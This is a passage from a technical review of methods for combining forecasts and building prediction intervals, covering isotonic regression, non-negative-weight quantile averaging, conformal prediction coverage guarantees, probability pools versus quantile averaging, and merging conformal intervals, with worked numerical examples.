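| Empirical stochastic | the same holds after sorting the forecasts on each occasion | A = (47, 50), B = (55, 48) |
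| Empirical increasing convex | the highest forecast, the sum of the two highest, and so on are at least as high on B | A = (47, 50), B = (46, 54) |

Each ordering can compare all the pairs that the one above it can, and some that it can't. The first suits forecasters with distinct identities, and the others suit interchangeable ones, such as the runs of a weather model. Of two panels with the same mean, the increasing convex order ranks the one with the wider spread higher. This ranking makes sense for rainfall, where one very wet run is a warning, but not for a symmetric quantity.

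Overfitting is a risk when few pairs of occasions are comparable under the ordering. If no two occasions are comparable, no constraint applies, and the best fit to the record puts all of each occasion's probability on its own outcome. With two unrelated forecasters, two random occasions are comparable componentwise half the time, and each further unrelated forecaster halves that share. Real forecasters usually agree about which occasions are high, which makes QRA's weights unstable but here makes far more pairs comparable.

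A new set of forecasts no longer has a single neighbour on each side, so the method needs another rule to place it. Henzi and colleagues take the nearest comparable past occasions below and above it. These give an upper and a lower bound for the probability at each threshold, and the method uses the midpoint. If the new set is not comparable with any past set, the method gives it the distribution of all past outcomes.

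In their rainfall study, Henzi and colleagues reduced 52 weather-model runs to three numbers before using the componentwise order. Lipiecki and Uniejewski tried four approaches with their 25 networks: the componentwise order (the same as the stochastic order here, because they had sorted the forecasts), the increasing convex order, IDR on the average forecast, and IDR on each network separately, followed by averaging the 25 distributions. They kept the last because it did best. The free software package *PostForecasts.jl* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2025) also averages separate fits. Averaging probably helps partly because it smooths out the steps in the distributions.

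### Non-negative weights

Lipiecki and Uniejewski's isotonic quantile regression averaging (iQRA) combines the two approaches. It keeps QRA's linear formula but requires every weight except the intercept to be zero or positive. For a linear formula, this is equivalent to the ordering assumption that a quantile never falls when any forecast rises. Because the formula extends beyond the range of past forecasts, iQRA's quantiles can exceed the highest past outcome, unlike IDR's.

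*Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* credits Wang and colleagues (2019) with an earlier, stricter constraint that also requires the weights to sum to one. iQRA does not restrict their sum, so the regression can still correct a forecaster whose forecasts move too much or too little.

The constraint also removes some forecasters. For the earlier pair, whose errors have standard deviations of 4 and 5, the best unconstrained weights at a correlation of 0.9 are 1.4 and −0.4. Without negative weights, the best choice is 1 and 0, which drops the worse forecaster and raises the standard deviation of the combined error only from 3.9 to 4.0. In a large panel of similar forecasters, many of the unconstrained weights are negative, and the constraint sets most of them to exactly zero. The lasso also removes forecasters, but the user has to choose the size of the penalty.

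On average, 14.2 per cent of the weights were nonzero in iQRA and 12.3 per cent in the lasso. For iQRA, that is between three and four of the 25 networks at each level. Both methods most often kept the lowest and highest forecasts. The lowest mattered more for the lower quantiles and the highest for the upper ones, so the interval widened with the range of the forecasts, as in the example with two forecasters.

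Non-negative weights limit how quickly the interval can widen as the forecasts spread apart. An upper end equal to the highest forecast plus half the range would need a negative weight on the lowest forecast. If the weights also sum to one, the interval can widen by no more than the range does. In the turbulent version of Example A, the range of the four forecasts averages 5.8 on calm occasions and 11.6 on turbulent ones, while the correct 95 per cent interval widens by 12.4. The constraint therefore allows less than half of the necessary widening. An unconstrained regression would not fully follow the range either, because the range of only four forecasts is so noisy. Non-negative weights also don't prevent crossing, since both formulas in the example with two forecasters have them and still crossed.

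### What theory promises

If the number of forecasters is fixed and the forecasts and outcomes are jointly stationary and ergodic, QRA's weights approach those with the lowest expected pinball loss as the window grows. These weights give the true conditional quantile only if that quantile is linear in the forecasts. Even if it isn't, marginal coverage is right in the limit because QRA includes an intercept, b(0). Changing b(0) moves the estimated quantile by the same amount on every occasion, so the expected loss is lowest when the overall share of outcomes below the estimated quantile is τ.

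The same argument applies to QRM, regression on factors and iQRA, none of which restricts the intercept. It also applies to the lasso and the smoothed loss in the limit, because the influence of the penalty and the bandwidth shrinks as the window grows. Expectile regression lacks this property, and its coverage depends on how the expectiles are converted back to quantiles.

For isotonic distributional regression, Henzi and colleagues prove that the estimated distributions approach the true ones under these conditions:

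- The occasions are independent and have the same distribution.
- Past forecasts cover every part of their range.
- The ordering assumption is true.
- The outcome's distribution changes continuously with the forecasts.
- With several forecasters, the largest group of mutually incomparable occasions grows more slowly than the record.

Normally distributed forecasts with no negative correlations meet the last condition. The independence condition is doubtful for forecast records, because large errors tend to come in runs. The theorem also doesn't cover the edges of the forecast range, where the four-point example went wrong.

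*Risk Bounds For Distributional Regression* (2025) shows that the excess CRPS over the true distributions shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), where n is the number of occasions in the record, so each doubling of the record should multiply the excess by about 0.63. Henzi and colleagues' simulations, with one input and a skewed outcome, agree well with this rate.

| Past occasions | CRPS of the method | Excess over the true distribution (3.516) | CRPS when the ordering fails |
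|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.604 | 0.088 | 3.605 |
| 1,000 | 3.568 | 0.052 | 3.569 |
| 2,000 | 3.548 | 0.032 | 3.549 |
| 4,000 | 3.535 | 0.019 | 3.536 |

Each doubling multiplied the excess by about 0.6, whereas a linear regression with the right form would halve it. For the last column, Henzi and colleagues subtracted 2 from the outcome whenever the input was 7 or more on a scale of 0 to 10. This breaks the ordering but made almost no difference to the score.

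These results all apply to long records, and none of the methods guarantees coverage for a record of a given length. With 25 forecasters and 26 past occasions, QRA can fit every outcome exactly. All the quantiles then coincide, so the 90 per cent interval is a single point. Isotonic distributional regression also gives single points for any record in which the forecasts put the outcomes in the right order. Conformal prediction can correct the intervals from either method, but it assumes that the occasions are exchangeable.

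## Conformal prediction and its coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction chooses the error quantile to guarantee marginal coverage for a record of any length if the errors are exchangeable. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the theory in a 2005 book, and much of the later work applies it to machine-learning models. The simplest version needs only a list of past errors, so a user who can't see the models can apply it.

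### Why the rank of the new error is enough

Suppose the user fixed the rule for combining the forecasts before collecting the n past errors. Each past occasion has a score that measures how badly the combined forecast missed, such as the absolute error |e|. The new occasion also has a score, which the user does not know yet.

1. If the n past scores and the new one are exchangeable and no two are equal, every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score therefore takes each rank from 1 to n+1 with the same probability, 1/(n+1).
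2. Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and let q be the k-th smallest past score.
3. The new score is at most q exactly when it is among the k smallest of all n+1 scores. This has probability k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α.
4. The outcome lies between c − q and c + q exactly when the new absolute error is at most q. The interval [c − q, c + q] therefore has coverage of at least 1 − α.

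Rounding up adds less than 1/(n+1) to the coverage. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016) proves the matching upper limit on coverage for regression. Tied scores can only raise the coverage, because the interval includes its endpoints. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) breaks ties with random noise, which keeps the ranks uniform. The coverage guarantee does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the skill of the forecaster.

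In Example B, the 19 absolute errors in order are

0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 9.

For 95 per cent, k = ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so q is 9 and the interval is [41, 59]. For 99 per cent, k = ⌈19.8⌉ = 20, but there are only 19 past scores, so the interval is unbounded. One new error in twenty will be larger than all 19 past ones, and we can't tell from those how much larger. A bounded interval needs at least (1 − α)/α past errors, which is 9 for 90 per cent, 19 for 95 per cent and 99 for 99 per cent.

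The same argument gives the guaranteed coverage of the plain error quantiles. Their 95 per cent interval for Example B was [44, 59], which runs from the smallest past error to the largest. A new error is the smallest of all twenty with probability 1/20 and the largest with probability 1/20, so the guaranteed coverage is only 90 per cent. In general, an interval from the a-th to the b-th sorted error has guaranteed coverage (b − a)/(n+1). The 80 per cent interval [45, 55] used the second and eighteenth errors, so its guaranteed coverage is exactly 80 per cent. The interpolated version, [45.8, 54.2], is guaranteed only 70 per cent, because the widest range between past errors that it fully contains runs from the third to the seventeenth.

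An interval based on absolute errors is symmetric around the forecast, so it doesn't correct bias. For the earlier forecaster, whose errors have mean −2 and standard deviation 5, a long record gives an 80 per cent conformal interval of the forecast plus or minus 6.9, with 16 per cent of outcomes below it and 4 per cent above. To correct the bias, the user can sort the signed errors and add those in places ⌊(n+1)α/2⌋ and ⌈(n+1)(1 − α/2)⌉ to the forecast. This moves the centre of the interval down by 2 and narrows it to plus or minus 6.4. Signed errors require a longer minimum record because each end needs its own extreme error, so a bounded 95 per cent interval takes 39 past errors instead of 19.

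### Coverage from one calibration window

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration windows the user might have had. The interval computed from the user's actual window may have coverage above or below the stated level.

If the errors are independent and have a continuous distribution, we can calculate the size of this variation. For each of the n scores, consider the probability that a new score is smaller. These probabilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The interval's coverage is the k-th smallest of them, so it has a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k.

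With 99 past errors and a 90 per cent interval, k is 90 and the coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90 per cent and a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. Coverage is between 84.7 and 94.4 per cent for nine windows in ten, and below 90 per cent for 46 per cent of windows.

| Past errors | k for a 90% interval | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
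|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 39 | 36 | 4.7 points | 14% |
| 99 | 90 | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 364 | 329 | 1.6 points | 0.2% |

Diaz-Martinez, Wang and Moraga (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Tools in R*, use the upper limit on coverage to choose the size of the calibration set. By their formula, for example, a 90 per cent interval needs 99 errors to keep its coverage from exceeding 91 per cent. They warn that the formula does not determine how close the coverage will be to the target in practice. The 91 per cent limit applies to the average over windows, and the table shows that coverage from a single window of 99 errors can easily be off by three points or more.

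A user who wants protection against an unlucky window can choose a larger past error. With 99 past errors, using the 95th smallest instead of the 90th gives at least 90 per cent coverage in 97 out of 100 windows.

Checking the interval against new outcomes adds more noise. Over the next 100 independent outcomes, the share inside the interval has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points. About half of the variance comes from the calibration window and half from the new outcomes. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that, for exchangeable data, the distribution of this share depends only on the stated level and the numbers of past and future occasions.

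Serial correlation in the errors makes the real variation larger, and Diaz-Martinez and colleagues warn that standard conformal methods can systematically undercover on time series.

### Keeping the weights apart from the errors

The rank argument fails if the user chose the combining rule on the same occasions that supply the errors, because the new score then tends to rank high. In the earlier example with 10 weights fitted to 40 occasions, correcting the rank barely reduces the shortfall in coverage.

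Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CALQA*, combined several models' quantile forecasts and searched thousands of weightings for the narrowest conformal interval with a nominal coverage of 90 per cent. When they kept the ordinary conformal correction for the winning weightings, the intervals covered only 84 to 90 per cent of new cases. Gasparin and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Online Model Aggregation*, state that conformal prediction works only if the user fixes the underlying model in advance.

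Equal weights and the median forecast both satisfy this condition without dividing the record. A user who prefers fitted weights can divide the record, fit the weights on one part and take the errors from the other. This method is called split conformal prediction, and *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) traces it to Papadopoulos and colleagues, who called it inductive conformal prediction.

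Splitting makes the combined forecast somewhat less accurate. With four forecasters, fitting minimum-variance weights on 20 occasions instead of all 40 raises the standard deviation of the combined forecast's error by about 5 per cent. Splitting also leaves only 20 errors for calibration, so a 95 per cent interval depends on the largest one.

If the user re-estimates the weights for each occasion from earlier occasions, the errors are genuine forecast errors, but the rank argument doesn't strictly apply to them. Each error depends on the occasions just before it, so reordering the errors would change their joint probability. The user then has to rely on Lee and Scholtes's result for long records instead of an exact guarantee. The same caution applies when forecasters refit their models as data arrive. Exchangeable outcomes don't guarantee exchangeable errors, so a user who can't see the models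 has to assume directly that the errors are exchangeable.

### Refitting with a candidate outcome

Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the record by including the new occasion in the fit. The user doesn't know its outcome, so the method tries one possible value after another. Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, apply this to weighted averages of statistical models:

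1. Choose a candidate value y for the new outcome, and add the new occasion with this outcome to the n past ones.
2. Estimate every model and all the weights on the n+1 occasions.
3. Compute the absolute residual of the averaged model on each of the n+1 occasions.
4. Find the share of these residuals that are at least as large as the new occasion's, counting its own. Keep y if the share is greater than α.
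5. Repeat for a fine grid of candidates. The values kept form the interval.

When the candidate is the true outcome, the fit treats all n+1 occasions alike and their residuals are exchangeable. By the rank argument, the true outcome then passes step 4 with probability at least 1 − α.

Their first theorem gives this guarantee for exchangeable data, and if the residuals have a continuous distribution, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n+1). The guarantee holds even if all the models are wrong, and the weights may depend on the data in any way, as long as reordering the occasions would not change them. Weights that favour recent occasions violate this symmetry condition, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) also gives for conformal prediction in general.

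The second theorem covers time series. It assumes stationarity and ergodicity instead of exchangeability, and coverage approaches 1 − α as the record grows. The estimated models and weights must converge, or at least the combined forecast must. The weaker condition is useful when forecasters are similar, because their individual weights can remain unstable while the weighted sum hardly changes.

In simulations with 150 independent observations, Qu and colleagues averaged 16 misspecified regression models. Coverage of their 90 per cent intervals was close to or above 90 per cent for all six weighting methods, and splitting the sample made the intervals only slightly wider. A second experiment simulated predicting stock returns from many slow-moving variables, with 100 or 200 observations. Coverage was again adequate, but weights from a regression of the outcome on the models' predictions gave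 noticeably wider intervals and somewhat lower coverage, especially with 100 observations.

The first application predicts the prices of 414 houses in Taipei by averaging 63 regressions, one for each combination of six features. Qu and colleagues left out each house in turn, predicted its price from the other 413 and found coverage within one percentage point of the stated level. The full-sample method could not have failed this test, because the enlarged data set is always the same 414 houses when the candidate equals the left-out house's actual price. The number of houses covered is therefore fixed in advance, at 394 out of 414 for a 95 per cent interval, apart from effects of the grid of candidate prices.

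The widths are more informative. Equal weights gave an average width of 32.7 price units, while the fitted weights gave between 31.4 and 31.7. The equal-weight intervals were wider because the larger models were better and equal weighting gave the small ones too much influence.

The second application, monthly forecasts of the return on American shares above the risk-free rate, is a genuine test. Qu and colleagues averaged 20 models with one predictor each, fitted them on a moving window of 212 months and made 100 predictions. Coverage was 94 to 96 per cent at the 95 per cent level and 90 or 91 per cent at the 90 per cent level. With 100 predictions, these figures have standard errors of about 2 and 3 percentage points, so the test would detect only large failures. The equally weighted average had a mean squared error of 0.0016, against 0.0019 to 0.0020 for averages with fitted weights. A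 random-walk benchmark also had an error of 0.0016, and its intervals were about as wide, so the 20 predictors did not noticeably improve accuracy or narrow the intervals.

Step 2 of the algorithm requires access to the models. Someone who has only the forecasts can refit only the weights that combine them, using the forecasts as inputs in place of the models' variables. The first theorem still applies if the rows of the record, each containing the forecasts and outcome for one occasion, are exchangeable.

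Example B applies the method with one fitted number, a bias correction. Let e be the candidate for the new error. The 19 past errors add up to 1, so the mean of all 20 is (1 + e)/20. For a 95 per cent interval, the user keeps e if some past error is at least as far from this mean as e is. This keeps values from −9.9 to 9, which gives the interval [40.1, 59]. Estimating the bias from the past errors alone, then adding and subtracting the largest residual, would give [41.1, 59] with no coverage guarantee. The lower end differs because including a low candidate in the mean lowers the estimated bias, which makes the candidate's residual smaller.

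The guarantee still holds with many weights but can become useless. If there are 25 forecasters, an intercept and only 25 past occasions, least squares fits all 26 rows (the past occasions and the new one) exactly for any candidate value. Every residual is then zero, so the method rejects no candidate and the interval is unbounded.

### Scores that let the width vary

Intervals from absolute errors, like the earlier ones from error quantiles, have the same width on every occasion. No method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the distribution, but the user can choose a score that makes the width vary with the circumstances. The marginal guarantee holds for any score computed by the same rule on every occasion.

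One choice is to divide the absolute error by d, the standard deviation of that occasion's forecasts. If q is the k-th smallest of these ratios, the interval is c ± q × d. Whether this improves the intervals depends on the size of the panel. The table uses the turbulent version of Example A, in which all error standard deviations double on one occasion in five. Its figures assume normal errors, a 95 per cent level and a record long enough to estimate q precisely.

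| Panel and score | Average half-width | Coverage, calm | Coverage, turbulent | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 forecasters, absolute error | 8.0 | 98.9% | 79% | 21.3 |
| 4 forecasters, error divided by d | 11.1 | 95% | 95% | 26.0 |
| 50 forecasters, absolute error | 7.2 | 98.9% | 79% | 19.3 |
| 50 forecasters, error divided by d | 6.9 | 95% | 95% | 16.3 |

Dividing by d gives the right coverage in both conditions, because doubling all the errors leaves the ratio unchanged. But with four forecasters, d is so noisy that the intervals are 39 per cent wider on average and the interval score is worse. With fifty, the intervals are narrower and the score is much better. If the spread of the errors never changed, dividing by d with four forecasters would make the intervals about 50 per cent wider than necessary.

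The interval also shrinks to a point whenever all the forecasts agree. Liu and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the largest of three quantities: the range of the members' forecasts, the average width of the members' own intervals and a positive constant. A user with only point forecasts can divide by the larger of the range and the constant. The user could also divide by the fitted standard deviation from ensemble model output statistics, √(c + d × D) in that method's notation, if they estimate its coefficients on separate occasions.

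Qu and colleagues estimate the divisor from their models' variables. In their simulation with independent data, this made the intervals noticeably wider, because the equation for the variance included every variable in the largest model. It worked better for the Taipei houses, where expensive houses got wider intervals but the average width increased only slightly. The widths of the 95 per cent intervals had a standard deviation of 8 to 10 price units, compared with at most 0.5 without scaling.

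Quantile regression already produces intervals of varying width, and a conformal step can correct their coverage. Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced this method in 2019 as conformalised quantile regression:

1. Fit the lower and upper quantile formulas on one part of the record, for example by quantile regression averaging. Call their values l and u.
2. On each occasion in the other part, compute the score max(l − y, y − u). It is the distance by which the outcome missed the interval, or a negative number if the outcome was inside.
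3. Let q be the k-th smallest score, with k as before.
4. The corrected interval is [l − q, u + q].

A positive q widens intervals that were too narrow, and a negative q narrows those that were too wide. In the earlier example with two forecasters, the 50 per cent interval was [51, 55] when both forecast 53, and [47, 59] when they forecast 57 and 49. If nine later occasions give the scores −2, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 7, then k is 5, q is 1, and the intervals become [50, 56] and [46, 60].

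The correction is the same for every occasion, so it can't repair a formula that fails in particular situations. For forecasts of 50 and 56, the quantiles had crossed, with the lower at 54 and the upper at 52. Applying the correction gives [53, 53], a single point. The marginal guarantee still holds because higher coverage on other occasions offsets the misses.

The same method can cover a whole day at once. On Liu and colleagues' electricity price data, uncorrected 80 per cent intervals contained 81 to 82 per cent of the hourly prices, but they contained all 24 of a day's prices on only 30 to 33 per cent of days. Liu and colleagues therefore give each day one score, the worst of its 24 hourly scores, and take the quantile over days. If the days are exchangeable, the corrected intervals contain all 24 prices of a new day with the stated probability, however strongly the hours within a day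 depend on each other.

### Conformal predictive distributions

Conformal prediction can give a full predictive distribution as a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the outcome is at most z, for every threshold z. If j of the n values c + e(i) are below z and none equals it, the limits are j/(n+1) and (j+1)/(n+1). They differ by 1/(n+1) because the new outcome may fall on either side of z.

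In Example B, 14 of the 19 values are below 52.5, so the probability of an outcome of at most 52.5 lies between 0.70 and 0.75. The distribution that puts probability 1/19 on each value gives 14/19, or 0.74, and stays within the limits at every threshold. Allen, Pescara and Ziegel (2026), in *Residual distribution predictive systems*, prove that adding past residuals to a point forecast in this way gives the same band as the usual conformal method if the forecasting rule is fitted on separate data. The same is true of residuals scaled by a measure of uncertainty.

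Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, extend the idea to other ways of producing distributions. Their starting point is a procedure that is calibrated on its own data. This means that if one picks an occasion at random from the record, its outcome is statistically consistent with the distribution that the procedure fitted for it. They turn such a procedure into a forecast with a guarantee:

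1. Add the new occasion to the record with a candidate outcome y′, run the procedure on all n+1 occasions and note the distribution for the new one.
2. Repeat for all possible values of y′.
3. At each threshold, take the lowest and the highest probability that appeared. These form the band.

One of the candidates is the true outcome. In the run that uses it, the new occasion is exchangeable with the past ones, as if picked at random from the record, so the distribution from that run is calibrated. The user doesn't know which run that is, but its distribution lies inside the band.

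Adding residuals to the forecast ensures correct marginal coverage at every level, and isotonic distributional regression gives a stronger guarantee. For example, when the calibrated distribution gives a probability of 0.3 to an outcome of at most z, the outcome is at most z 30 per cent of the time. This holds even if outcomes do not tend to rise with the forecast, because isotonic regression is always calibrated on the data it was fitted to.

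If the ordering is fixed in advance, computing the isotonic band takes only two runs, one with a very low candidate outcome and one with a very high one. In the four-point example, the past forecasts are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the outcomes are 14, 33, 21 and 27. A new forecast of 36 gives the following limits.

| Threshold z | Lowest probability of at most z | Highest | Plain isotonic regression |
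|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | ⅓ | 0 |
| 21 | 0 | ⅔ | 0.20 |
| 27 | ½ | ¾ | 0.67 |
| 33 | ½ | 1 | 1 |

Plain isotonic regression gave a probability of 1 that the outcome would not exceed 33, while the band allows a probability of up to one half that it will. For a forecast of 55, which is beyond the range of the record, the band allows any probability from 0 to 1 for an outcome of at most 33. The band describes what can be learned from four occasions more accurately than the plain method's probability of 1.

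Allen and colleagues call the largest gap between the limits the thickness of the band. With added residuals the thickness is always 1/(n+1), but in the isotonic band it grows where similar forecasts are rare. They prove that the expected gap at any threshold is at most 14 × n^(−1/6). This bound falls below 1, the largest possible gap, only when n exceeds 7.5 million, so it is of little use for records of ordinary length. The measured gaps are much smaller. To obtain a single distribution, they suggest u − ½u² + ½l² at each threshold, where l and u are the lower and upper limits. This choice minimises the largest possible extra loss from not knowing the right run, under the squared error that the CRPS adds up.

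In a simulation with 2,000 past cases, where the spread of the outcome grew with the input, the isotonic method's CRPS was about 8 per cent lower than that of a conformal version of least squares. The least squares method adds residuals of one common shape to every forecast. Both methods had correct marginal coverage, but least squares overstated the uncertainty at low inputs and understated it at high ones.

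For patients' length of stay in 18 Swiss intensive care units, the isotonic method's CRPS was 10 per cent lower. The method reproduced the jumps in the distribution at the times of day when units usually discharge patients, which least squares smoothed over. Each unit had more than 10,000 recorded admissions, and only 54 of the 77,312 test cases had a thickness of 1.

For next-day temperatures at 35 European weather stations, the two methods scored about the same, because the uncertainty hardly depended on the forecast. Allen, Pescara and Ziegel note that methods with the stronger guarantees typically need a lot of data, and recommend the simpler residual method where observations accumulate slowly, as in seasonal forecasting. Observations from a quarterly economic survey also accumulate slowly.

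## Combining before or after the intervals are built

A user can average the K forecasts and build one interval from the average's past errors, or build a distribution around each forecast from that forecaster's own errors and then combine the K distributions. The second method doesn't require the forecasters' records to cover the same periods, so a panel member who joined last year and one who has answered for twenty years can both contribute. But the resulting interval tends to be too wide, because each distribution describes the error of a single forecaster, and the average of the forecasts is usually more accurate than a single forecaster.

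### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

Let Fₖ(x) be the probability that forecaster k's distribution gives to an outcome of at most x, and let Qₖ(p) be its quantile at level p. The linear pool averages the probabilities at each threshold, and quantile averaging (also known as Vincent averaging) averages the quantiles at each level:

linear pool: F(x) = Σₖ w(k) Fₖ(x)

quantile average: Q(p) = Σₖ w(k) Qₖ(p)

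The weights are not negative and add up to one.

Suppose two forecasters predict 48 and 52, and each one's past errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Their distributions give probabilities of 0.159 and 0.010 to an outcome of at most 45, so the pool gives it the average, 0.084. Their 5 per cent quantiles are 43.1 and 47.1, so the 5 per cent quantile of the quantile average is 45.1.

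Drawing from the pool is the same as picking a forecaster at random and then drawing from that forecaster's distribution. The pool's variance is therefore the average variance, 9, plus the variance of the two means, 4, which gives a standard deviation of √13 ≈ 3.6. Averaging the quantiles of normal distributions gives another normal distribution with the average mean and the average standard deviation, here 50 and 3. The last row of the table shows the result of combining the point forecasts before building the interval, assuming the two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

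| Method | Standard deviation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 3.6 | [44.1, 55.9] |
| Quantile average | 3.0 | [45.1, 54.9] |
| Mean forecast with its own errors | 2.6 | [45.7, 54.3] |

*Multi-Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* states that the pool and the quantile average always have the same mean, and that the quantile average never has the larger variance.

### Why a pool of calibrated distributions is too wide

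In Example A, each forecaster's error variance of 16 is the sum of the mean forecast's error variance, 10, and the variance due to the spread of the forecasts, 6. The quantile average has a variance of 16, while the pool counts the spread again and has an average variance of 22. A nominal 95 per cent interval therefore covers 98.7 per cent of outcomes with the quantile average and more than 99 per cent with the pool, even though all four individual distributions are calibrated.

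Gneiting and Ranjan (2013) proved in *Combining predictive distributions* that a linear pool of differing calibrated distributions is too spread out, whatever the shape of the distributions and however the forecasters' errors are related. Their proof uses the probability integral transform, the probability that a distribution gave to values up to the actual outcome. For a calibrated forecaster k, this number Zₖ is uniform between 0 and 1 over many occasions, so its variance is 1/12. For the pool it is Z = Σₖ w(k) Zₖ, a weighted average of the forecasters' numbers. The variance of a weighted average cannot exceed the largest individual variance, and here it reaches 1/12 only if all the Zₖ are always equal, which would mean that the forecasters always issue the same distribution. Otherwise the variance of Z is below 1/12, so outcomes fall near the middle of the pool too often and in its tails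 too rarely, and its intervals are too wide.

The theorem applies to this variance, not to any one interval, so a pool can still undercover at a particular level if the forecasters' misses happen to coincide.

Gneiting and Ranjan discuss two corrections. The spread-adjusted pool multiplies the spread of each distribution around its median by a factor c before pooling. In Example A, c = 0.5 brings the average variance to 0.25 × 16 + 6 = 10, which is correct. The weather forecasters who introduced the method estimated factors between 0.65 and 1.03. The beta-transformed pool leaves the distributions unchanged and passes the pooled probability through a flexible curve, the distribution function of a beta distribution. Both methods need past outcomes to estimate c or the curve. A user with such a record could also build the interval from the combined forecast's own past errors, which need no adjustment,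 but that interval would not widen when the forecasts disagree more.

### When the extra width helps

The pool's extra width is useful if the individual distributions are too narrow. Suppose the forecasters in Example A believe that their standard deviation is 2 when it is 4. The quantile average then has a standard deviation of 2, and its 95 per cent interval contains only 78 per cent of outcomes. The pool's average variance is 4 + 6 = 10, which equals the error variance of the mean forecast.

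Experts who state their own quantiles are often overconfident. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) reanalysed 49 studies in which 530 experts gave quantiles for questions with known answers. A statistical test at the 5 per cent level rejected the accuracy of about three-quarters of the individual experts. It rejected the quantile average in 28 of the 49 studies and the equally weighted pool of the experts' distributions in only 2. Averaging quantiles gives an interval as wide as the experts' intervals are on average, so it is too narrow when theirs are. However, the quantile average was about twice as informative as the pool on Cooke's measure, and the average product of accuracy and informativeness was almost the same for both, at 0.14 for the quantile average and 0.15 for the pool.

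Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) argue for averaging quantiles in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* The quantile average is always sharper than the probability pool, and they argue that its shape can make it the better forecast even when the pool is already overconfident. It outperformed the pool on growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Members of that survey tend to overstate their uncertainty, as Krüger and Plett also found, so a method that adds no width has an advantage there. In Krüger and Plett's comparison, though, the two averages scored about the same.

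The two methods differ most when the forecasts are far apart. If the forecasts in the first example were 40 and 60, the pool's standard deviation would rise to 10.4, while the quantile average would still be normal with mean 50 and standard deviation 3. An outcome of 50 would then be the most likely value under the quantile average, even though it would mean that both forecasters had missed by more than three standard deviations. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* bases the choice on what the disagreement means. Pooling treats it as real uncertainty about the outcome, while quantile averaging treats it as sampling error that should cancel. The article deals with epidemic projections under assumptions that may never come true, such as a particular vaccination policy, so no outcomes exist to settle the question. A user with a record of outcomes can check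 which method gives better coverage.

As a compromise, the American COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub dropped the highest and lowest of the teams' probabilities at each threshold and averaged the rest, according to *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*. This gives narrower intervals than averaging all of them.

Marcjasz, Uniejewski and Weron (2020), in *Probabilistic electricity price forecasting with NARX networks*, compared the two orders directly. Their point forecasts came from small neural networks trained many times from different random starting values. One method, the quantile regression machine, averages the runs and then applies one quantile regression to the average. The other builds a distribution from each run's forecasts and then combines the distributions. The second method was more accurate, but they suggest the first where speed is critical. They also confirmed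 an earlier finding that averaging probabilities beats averaging quantiles for electricity prices.

Both results are probably due in part to quantile regression intervals for electricity prices being too narrow, which pooling would partly correct. They are weaker evidence for distributions built from genuine forecast errors, where the individual widths are already about right.

### Merging several conformal intervals

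Sometimes the user has K finished intervals for the same outcome, each of which misses it with probability at most α. They may be conformal intervals around the individual forecasts, or intervals that different methods gave for one combined forecast. Three simple rules for combining them have guarantees even when nobody knows how the misses are related.

The union contains every value that lies in at least one interval. It contains the first interval, so it misses the outcome with probability at most α.

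The intersection of the K intervals misses the outcome whenever any one of them does, so its miss probability is at most the sum of their miss probabilities, or Kα.

The majority vote contains every value that lies in more than half of the K intervals. If each interval misses the outcome with probability at most α, the expected number of misses is at most Kα. The vote misses the outcome only if at least K/2 of the intervals do. If this happens with probability P, the expected number of misses is at least P × K/2. So P × K/2 ≤ Kα, which means the vote misses the outcome with probability at most 2α.

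Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, give this argument and extend it to other thresholds. If the combined set keeps only values with more than a share τ of the votes, its miss probability is at most α/(1 − τ). When the number of intervals K is odd, the majority-vote bound improves slightly to 2αK/(K + 1).

The table applies the rules to Example A with forecasts of 48, 50, 52 and 54. The record is long, so each forecaster's 95 per cent interval is the forecast plus or minus 7.8. The last column assumes normal errors.

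| Rule | Interval | Guaranteed coverage | Coverage in Example A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | [40.2, 61.8] | 95% | over 99% |
| Majority vote | [44.2, 57.8] | 90% | 97% |
| Intersection | [46.2, 55.8] | 80% | 84% |
| Mean forecast with its own errors | [44.8, 57.2] | 95% | 95% |

The majority vote does much better here than its guarantee, because its worst case requires the intervals to miss in a particular pattern. For example, three 90 per cent intervals could all contain the outcome on 85 per cent of occasions, with exactly two missing on the other 15 per cent, each pair equally often. Each interval then misses 10 per cent of the time, but the vote misses 15 per cent. If the three always missed together, the vote would miss 10 per cent of the time, and if they missed independently, only 2.8 per cent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the bound as basic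 reassurance that coverage cannot collapse, and says that coverage should rise when the intervals carry distinct information.

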